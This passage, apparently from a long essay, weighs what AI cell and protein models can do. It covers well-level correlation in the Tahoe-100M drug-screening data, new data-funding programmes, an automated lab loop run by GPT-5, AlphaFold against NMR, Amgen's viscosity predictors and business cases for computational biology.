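With 1,600 cells in each group, the standard error is 0.025. A change of 0.05, or a tenth of the gene's activity, is two standard errors, which is roughly where scientists begin to take a difference seriously. With 400 cells in each group, the change would have to be a fifth of the gene's activity to be as convincing. Parse found the same tendency in practice, detecting fewer affected genes as it discarded more cells from one plate.

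The formula assumes that each cell is an independent observation, but *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations* (Huang, 2026) shows that this assumption fails in Tahoe-100M. All the cells in a well go through the same seeding, handling and chemistry, so a small error in any of these steps affects all 50 lines at once.

Huang first compared the two control wells on each of 13 plates. Neither well contained a drug, so if the cell lines were independent, the small differences between the wells should have been unrelated from one line to the next. Instead, the same genes tended to rise or fall together across lines. Huang could predict one line's difference from those of the others with a median correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. Control wells on other plates also predicted the difference, though less accurately, so some of the correlation came from the wells'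 positions on the plate.

Wells with drugs showed the same problem. Huang took 18 pairs of wells that had received the same drug and dose at different positions, and predicted each line's response from the average response of the other lines. The correlation was 0.68 when the other lines came from the same well and only 0.38 when they came from the paired well. Huang estimates that about a third of what two halves of a well have in common does not recur in the paired well. This estimate rests on only nine drugs, so the plausible range is 22 to 58 percent.

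Some of the labels are doubtful too. Two wells that respond strongly to the same drug should resemble each other. On plates 6 and 14, which repeat each other well by well, 17 of 18 such pairs were similar. When Huang compared plate 13 with its supposed repeats elsewhere, only one pair in ten were. The public data aren't enough to determine whether the problem was in the records, the dosing or the handling.

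The developers had reason to expect better. According to the abstract of *Tahoe-100M*, pooling reduces batch effects, the spurious differences that arise when people process samples separately. Pooling makes it fairer to compare two lines in the same well, but any accident in that well affects both. Parse cited plates 6 and 14 as evidence of reproducibility because their cells grouped by cell line and not by plate. That is a lenient test, because cancer lines differ so much from one another that they could form separate groups even if the much smaller effects of the drugs had not repeated well.

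This matters for the results that made Hershberg optimistic. A common test, introduced with State, withholds five cell lines and trains the model on the others, including cells from the same wells as the withheld ones. A model can therefore raise its score by learning effects specific to a well. Huang retrained two published models that take a measured drug response as input, and their scores fell by about a quarter to a third when that response came from a repeat well. State works differently and may benefit more or less from the shared wells.

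Money for a new dataset should go to more wells before more cells. Tahoe-100M's 57,000 conditions come from only about 1,300 drug-treated wells. Extra cells from the same well reduce the random noise in the formula, but not an error they all share. They may also add little to training, since Conci and colleagues' small network stayed accurate with a fraction of the cells.

The choice of cells is another limit. All 50 lines are cancers that have adapted to the laboratory, and healthy cells may react differently. Better data is starting to arrive. In *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells*, Zhu, Dann and their colleagues turned down genes across the genome in immune cells from four donors. (Perturb-seq is an experiment that changes genes in many cells and measures the effects with single-cell RNA sequencing.) They measured the cells at rest and 8 and 48 hours after stimulation,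 and found that turning down some genes had different effects in resting and stimulated cells. A model therefore needs data on the same perturbation in more than one state, even within one cell type.

### The new data programmes

In January 2026 Biohub announced that it would fund a larger dataset jointly with Tahoe and Arc. Tahoe is to produce more than 120 million cells covering 225,000 combinations of drugs and patient models, about four times as many combinations as in Tahoe-100M. That is about 530 cells per combination. By the formula above, the smallest detectable change in the example gene would rise from about 10 percent to 17 percent. For training a model, the extra combinations look worth the loss of sensitivity, provided that they are spread over enough wells. The three partners will share the data among themselves first and release it openly later, but they set no date.

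Biohub also has a much broader programme. Its Billion Cells Project, which began in 2025, coordinates 17 projects at universities and research institutes. In April 2026 Biohub launched the five-year Virtual Biology Initiative with $500 million, and said that an accurate model of the cell would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. It cited the Protein Data Bank as an example of what researchers can build together.

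The initiative grew to $1.8 billion in October, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). Much of this isn't new money. Biohub's $500 million was already in place, and the National Institutes of Health is contributing datasets and archives that cost the US government more than $500 million in earlier years. The new commitments total about $800 million, with more than $500 million over five years from the Department of Energy and $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta combined.

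The data will eventually be public, but the commercial funders get a year of exclusive access first (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*). Alex Rives of Biohub defended this as a necessary incentive. It is a real departure from the Protein Data Bank model, though a year's delay is a small drawback if the companies would otherwise have kept their money or produced the data in private. For now the programme is mostly a set of commitments, and its partners are still working out shared standards.

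### Plesa's objection

Biology may not need more cells of the same kind. Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building predictive models of how human cells age, argued in September 2026 that the instruments are the problem. Biologists want to measure a cell quickly, broadly and without killing it, and he says existing tools manage at most two of the three. Fluorescent tags let a microscope follow a living cell in real time, but only three or four proteins at once, because the colours start to blend. RNA sequencing covers thousands of genes, but it kills the cell and takes days. RNA also changes over hours, too slowly to track a white blood cell that changes course within seconds as it chases a bacterium.

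Researchers can kill a new batch of cells at each time point and string the results together. Plesa objects that this joins measurements of different cells, and that the average of many paths may be a path that no cell took. For example, if half the cells in a dish respond to a drug in the first hour and half in the tenth, the average shows a half-complete response for nine hours, even though no cell was ever in that state.

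Plesa wants instruments that can control far more of a cell than biologists can now, by continually measuring its state and correcting it. Early rockets flew on a course that engineers had set before launch, and often missed by miles. A modern rocket can land on a barge because it keeps measuring and correcting its position. Biologists can already do something similar with one property of a cell. The voltage clamp, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to study nerves, measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and feeds in just enough current to hold it steady. Hodgkin and Huxley learned how the membrane worked from the amount of current needed, and their 1952 equations still predict nerve impulses.

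Biohub's data builders agree with much of this diagnosis. Carr writes that researchers cannot rely on static snapshots to understand disease, and makes imaging cells over time one of three priorities, alongside cell diversity and perturbations. Most of Biohub's own $500 million goes to new ways of measuring, imaging and engineering cells, including microscopes meant to follow millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Some of the other work would not satisfy Plesa. Cryo-electron tomography, for example, shows a cell in near-atomic detail but uses frozen samples, so it cannot follow the cell as it changes.

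The remaining disagreement is about whether snapshots are worth collecting in the meantime, and the data builders have the better case. A company that wants to know which of a thousand compounds makes tumour cells less active after a day can learn a lot from averages over dead cells. Plesa is right that no amount of such data will teach a model to steer an individual cell from minute to minute. But the title of Plesa's essay, *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, overstates its argument, because the instruments the essay calls for would produce a great deal of data.

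### Automated laboratories

Robots are the other way to scale up experiments. In the June 2026 essay on the Cold Spring Harbor conference, Hershberg describes LabOS, a system from Le Cong's group at Stanford that combines software with smart glasses and robots. The first version gives scientists an AI assistant at the bench, and a later one is supposed to let robots do the work alone. Hershberg writes that the audience reacted with "a mix of excitement, dismissiveness, and anxiety". He was a little excited too, but noted that scientists have dreamed of automated labs for decades and still do most of their work by hand.

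For cell models, the hope is that robots will run the loop that Bunne and colleagues proposed, in which each round of experiments tests the model's least certain predictions and the results are used to retrain it. Choosing the right experiments matters more than automating them. A laboratory that tested 10,000 pairs of genes a week would need almost 400 years to test all 200 million, so the loop is useful only if the model can learn to predict the results for most pairs from a small, well-chosen share.

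Bioengineers have long worked in a similar cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. Another essay in The Century of Biology reports that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who has watched the idea spread for two decades, regrets its dominance because it lets the field treat endless trial and error as normal. His laboratory instead used a physical simulation of jostling molecules to choose the ingredients for a protein-making mixture, and could set the speed of production without first fitting the simulation to its own experiments. Hershberg remains "a huge fan of data-driven biology", but asks whether building physical constraints into neural networks would let them learn from less data, an attractive idea when data is this expensive.

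Endy's mixture used cell-free protein synthesis, in which researchers take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a tube. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, reported a test of the automated loop that used the same technique. They connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots. GPT-5 proposed recipes, the robots mixed them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds the system tried more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 percent compared with the previous best.

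This is good evidence that an AI system can run a long series of experiments and improve on expert work, but weak evidence about virtual cells. The tubes contained no living cells, the goal was a single number that a machine can read easily, and GPT-5 only had to find a better recipe, without learning to predict how thousands of genes would respond to an unfamiliar change. Living cells also take time to respond. Tahoe's cells needed a day with each drug before anyone could measure them, and a faster robot would not have shortened that time.

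## Which experiments computation could replace

A trained model can predict a result in seconds, without waiting for cells to grow. In November 2025 Hershberg argued in The Century of Biology that this could change what laboratories are for. Deep learning approximates functions, and a function is anything that turns an input into an output. An experiment does this too. A crystallographer, for example, starts with a chain of amino acids and ends with its shape. A network trained on enough results from one kind of experiment therefore approximates that experiment.

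Once researchers trust a model's approximation, the physical experiment becomes "a verification step" for the model's most promising predictions. Hershberg calls this an inversion because scientists used to collect data and then fit a model to it, but many now start with a model's prediction and refine it with data.

### Can a prediction beat a measurement?

Hershberg grants that predicted protein structures are still less accurate than measured ones. He thinks this could change because a model can average out experimental noise, draw on a huge store of earlier results, and interpolate between nearby data points.

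The first reason is that averaging reduces random error. If 100 laboratories each measure a quantity with a random error of 10 percent, the average of their results has an error of about 1 percent, and a model that has learned the average will be closer to the truth than a typical laboratory's result. But the model will reproduce any error that all the measurements share, such as one that affects every measurement from the same Tahoe-100M well.

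Hershberg supports the second reason with a comparison of AlphaFold 2 and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution. Fowler and Williamson (2022) compared the two on 904 human proteins in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*. For each structure, they calculated how rigid each part of the protein would be if the structure were correct, then checked this against the rigidity implied by the raw NMR signals. On a scale from 0 to 200, AlphaFold scored 28 points higher than NMR on average. It was at least 50 points better for 30 percent of the proteins and at least 50 points worse for 2 percent.

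AlphaFold did better mainly because its structures had more of the hydrogen bonds that hold a protein stiff, and had them in the right places. It was trained on crystal structures, which are generally more accurate than NMR structures. The study therefore shows that a model trained on a more accurate kind of measurement can beat a less accurate kind, which is a narrower finding than Hershberg's question about inference and measurement suggests. NMR also produces a set of possible structures for each protein, and when Fowler and Williamson used only the best of each set, AlphaFold's lead fell to 2 points.

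In one case, AlphaFold's prediction was more accurate than the experimental structure. Every entry in a 2020 prediction contest, including AlphaFold's, scored badly on one protein when judged against its NMR structure. The experimenters' list of signals had left out many that were in their data. When researchers restored the missing signals and used AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the new structure closely resembled the prediction.

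AlphaFold's weak point is proteins that move. Many of the proteins on which NMR did much better were flexible, though AlphaFold's predictions for them often had low confidence. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* found that AlphaFold matched NMR on small, fairly rigid proteins but could not model a protein's alternative shapes or its motion. Hershberg made the same point about proteins in The Century of Biology in June 2026.

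Interpolation, the third reason, works well for proteins. The review *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test in which chemists linked parts of proteins that lay close together inside human cells. For proteins whose structures nobody had solved experimentally, AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions were consistent with 92 percent of the links within a chain, which is about the usual share for measured structures.

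With little data, interpolation can fail completely. *Low-data interpretable deep learning prediction of antibody viscosity* tested an older formula fitted to just 14 antibodies. On two sets of different antibodies, its predictions correlated negatively with the measurements, so it tended to rank thicker solutions as thinner. The formula also came from measurements at a higher concentration, which may explain part of the failure.

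### A complex that nobody has seen

Hershberg's most striking example is about how sperm and egg join. For *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, Deneke, Blaha and colleagues used a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together to test four sperm proteins against about 1,400 candidates, or some 5,600 pairs. It predicted that a little-known protein, Tmem81, forms a complex with two proteins already known to be essential. The team then showed in the laboratory that males need Tmem81 to be fertile.

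In 2026 the same laboratory proposed a larger assembly called SPARK, which combines all the known sperm fertilization factors with two new ones. Deneke, Suwita and colleagues report in *The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization* that its parts depend on one another for stability in mature sperm, and that disrupting any one of them makes male zebrafish and mice sterile. Hershberg says the structure is a prediction, because purifying all the parts to test it directly is extraordinarily difficult.

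The genetic tests are good evidence that the proteins work together, but they might have given the same results if the proteins fitted together differently. Hershberg therefore goes too far when he compares the models to a "digital microscope" with finer resolution than laboratory instruments. The screen picked a few promising proteins out of thousands of pairs, which is valuable even if some details of the predicted shape are wrong.

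### Three stories and six blanks

Hershberg outlines three scenarios for how businesses might grow from this. Each ends with a forecast for ten years ahead that leaves two numbers for readers to fill in.

| Story | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Computation as a laboratory supply | Billions of dollars spent on AI computing in biology | Share of this spending that goes to new startups |
| Computation in place of experiments | Percentage of experiments in the research market that are computational | Share of these experiments that new startups run |
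| Models that guide drug decisions | Millions of dollars spent per drug programme on AI tools for critical decisions | Share of this spending that goes to new startups |

The forecasts cannot turn out to be wrong while their blanks are unfilled. Hershberg acknowledges this, calling them narratives and adding that "nobody knows the answer".

The first story compares computation to DNA sequencing. Biologists spent nothing on high-throughput sequencing 25 years ago and now spend about $10 billion a year, much of it on chemicals that each experiment uses up. Hershberg expects computing to become a similar running cost and cites the AlphaFold database's more than two million users as a sign of demand. Hershberg estimates that the world has 1.8 to 2.6 million biology researchers, which would mean that nearly all of them use the database. But the database is a free collection of finished predictions,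 and looking one up requires hardly any computing. Its popularity shows that biologists want predictions, but not how much they would pay for them.

### Amgen's viscosity model

In the second story, computation takes over work that drug companies now send to contract research organisations, firms that run experiments for others. Hershberg puts this market at about $30 billion a year. A new kind of contractor might offer 20 or 30 simulated experiments and verify the best results in a laboratory.

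The drug company Amgen is the model for replacing experiments with computation. Patients can inject many antibody drugs at home, but only if the concentrated solution is thin enough to pass through a needle. Amgen's scientists used to make a few hundred milligrams of a protein to test its viscosity. Now they first run an algorithm on its sequence, and they don't make the protein if the predicted viscosity is too high.

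Amgen's data from 35 years of research had a serious gap, according to *Development of in silico models to predict viscosity and mouse clearance* (2023), although Hershberg assumes the data were sufficient to train such a model. Amgen had always dropped badly behaved proteins early, so its records of the most expensive tests contained too few failures for a model to learn from. The company therefore chose 83 antibodies to include both good and bad properties, and produced at least 200 milligrams of each.

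The viscosity model used 71 of them and predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether a solution would be thicker than 15 centipoise (water is about 1). It was a simple statistical classifier, because more complex models overfitted such a small dataset. The best version also needed results from quick laboratory tests, so someone still had to make each protein. Amgen had no separate set of antibodies for a final test, and warned that the model might do worse on new ones.

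A later version of the model needs only the antibody's sequence. *Sequence-Based Viscosity Prediction for Rapid Antibody Engineering* (Estes, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amgen used it to reduce the viscosity of an antibody that measured 34 centipoise. The model classified 74 combinations of mutations. The team made 20 variants, including controls, and could measure 16. The model was right about all eight variants it had predicted to be too thick and five of the eight it had predicted to be thin enough, or 13 of 16 (81 percent). Predicting "too thick" every time would have been right about 11. The least viscous variant measured 13 centipoise. The team estimated that screening by computer could save about two months.

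This is a real but modest case of computation replacing experiments. It also shows a problem with treating the laboratory as a verification step. If a company makes only the proteins a model approves, it will discover every bad protein the model approved but none of the good ones it rejected. Estes and colleagues could check for both kinds of error because they also made variants the model had rejected. A company that relies on such a filter should keep making a few rejected proteins for the same reason.

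Amgen's *Bio Meets Tech* (2025) reports about 80 percent accuracy for the company's viscosity model and says that a loop of AI design and robotic testing has tripled the speed of its protein engineering. The speedup is Amgen's own figure for the whole loop, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### What cheaper experiments would do to the laboratory

Hershberg bets that if a computational experiment cost a tenth as much as a physical one, researchers would find at least ten times as many to do. Suppose they now run 100 laboratory experiments at a price of 1 each, then move 50 of them to computers at 0.1 each. Spending falls from 100 to 55. The table shows what happens if the number of computational experiments then grows while the other 50 stay in the laboratory.

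| Computational experiments | Share of all experiments | Total spending | Computation's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 55 | 9% |
| 200 | 80% | 70 | 29% |
| 500 | 91% | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 150 | 67% |

At 500 computational experiments, ten times the original 50, total spending is back at 100. Computation accounts for 91 percent of experiments but only half of the spending. The biophysicist Stephen Quake, whom Hershberg quotes, imagines cell biology going from 90 percent experimental to 90 percent computational. In this example, that shift happens even though laboratory work doesn't fall any further after the first 50 experiments move. If researchers also verify one in ten of the 500 predictions, they need another 50 laboratory experiments, which brings the number of laboratory experiments back to the original 100.

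Hershberg expects such growth in demand for predictions because scientists kept finding new uses for sequencing as it became cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because each sequencing run adds a new measurement, while all of a model's predictions rest on the same training data. Demand will probably grow as fast as Hershberg hopes only where the models are accurate enough to be worth using many times.

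### Where virtual cells fit

Hershberg ranks virtual cells far below protein models but thinks they "may already be surprisingly close to replacing some experiments", because laboratories can test so few of the possible combinations of genes and cell types. The standard is lower than for viscosity. A model that picks which 100 of a million experiments to run only has to choose better than researchers would without it, even if its predictions are less accurate than measurements.

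There is good evidence that a model can choose which compounds to test. *Active learning framework leveraging transcriptomics identifies modulators of disease phenotypes* (DeMeo, Nesbitt and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugReflector, a model that learned from the gene expression that more than 9,500 compounds produced in 52 cell lines. A researcher specifies a desired change in gene expression, and the model ranks compounds by how likely they are to cause it. The team then tested its choices on real cells. The abstract reports that the hit rate was 13 to 17 times higher in two searches for compounds that affect blood cells.

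If an ordinary screen found one useful compound in every 1,000, a 15-fold improvement would find 15. A team that wanted 15 hits could then test 1,000 compounds instead of 15,000, even though 985 of the 1,000 would fail. This supports Hershberg's argument that an unreliable model can still save a lot of work. It supports virtual cells in the usual sense less strongly, because DrugReflector ranks known compounds and does not predict a cell's full response to a new one. *VCBench* (2026) found that models that attempt such predictions still perform poorly on unfamiliar perturbations.

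### Axiom and the cost of a wrong drug

In the third story, models provide information that no existing experiment can match. Hershberg bases it on an argument by Brandon White, co-founder of the startup Axiom, that a tool is worth more the closer it is to the major decisions about a drug. In one illustrative calculation Hershberg cites, a drug programme is worth $3 million at the start and over $1 billion after a successful mid-stage trial. White chose to predict toxicity, starting with liver damage.

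Axiom has exposed human liver cells to more than 100,000 molecules and used software to identify and label nearly 400 million cells in the resulting images. Hershberg writes that it combines this data with records of how over 10,000 molecules affected people in clinical trials. The human records are scarcer, and they matter more because the aim is to predict harm to patients. In *Eliminating drug toxicity with AI* (April 2025), Dhaliwal counted 5,200 assessments of how likely a drug was to injure patients' livers.

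Hershberg says that Axiom's models already outperform many laboratory tests for toxicity, and Dhaliwal makes a similar claim. Neither gives figures, and both have a stake in the company. Dhaliwal was announcing an investment by Amplify, which led Axiom's $7 million first round in 2023 and later invested again. Hershberg, now a partner at Amplify, put personal savings into the first round, as he discloses in the essay. The claim may well be true, but a published test on drugs that were not in the models' training data is needed to confirm it.

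Hershberg also says that about half of drugs in clinical trials fail because of toxicity, which looks high. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that a quarter fail because of safety problems that animal tests missed, and Cedars-Sinai (2026), a Los Angeles medical centre, says that more than 30 percent of trials fail because of adverse reactions. Even a quarter would leave a large market, which has attracted competitors. One of them, Inductive Bio, has US government funding for its own toxicity models and will work with the Food and Drug Administration to determine whether regulators can rely on them. Such an outside check would be more persuasive than an investor's endorsement.

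### Why not just make drugs?

Many people in biotechnology doubt that selling such tools is a good business. Their standard example is Schrödinger, which has sold drug discovery software for 35 years and was worth about $1.5 billion when Hershberg wrote. Another company, Nimbus, used Schrödinger's technology to develop a single drug programme that sold for more than $4 billion. They conclude that anyone with a great discovery tool should use it to make drugs. Amgen's viscosity project is a similar case. The team used Schrödinger's software to find which patches on the antibody's surface were worth changing, but any profits from the drug would go mainly to Amgen.

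Hershberg sees "a kernel of truth" in this objection, but replies that selling infrastructure can be enormously profitable in other industries. The chip designer Nvidia became the most valuable company in history by supplying other companies. Cadence takes in over $3 billion a year because its customers can hardly work without its chip-design software. Hershberg thinks Axiom could become as indispensable to drug companies. Shared tools would also save each company from rebuilding the same things.

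The Schrödinger comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets a whole company against one of the most successful drugs made with its software and ignores the programmes that failed. But one of Hershberg's own examples supports the sceptics, because the company closer to the patient had become more valuable. Natera, which sells medical tests based on sequencing, was worth about $31 billion, while Illumina, which supplies the underlying technology, was worth about $18 billion.

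Hershberg also asks what would stop competition among providers of computational experiments from driving prices to almost nothing. He suggests better models, software that customers find hard to leave, or access to computing power. None of these is a secure advantage, because Amgen can build its own models and Google DeepMind gives away millions of predicted structures. Low prices would be excellent for biologists but could make selling predictions a poor investment.
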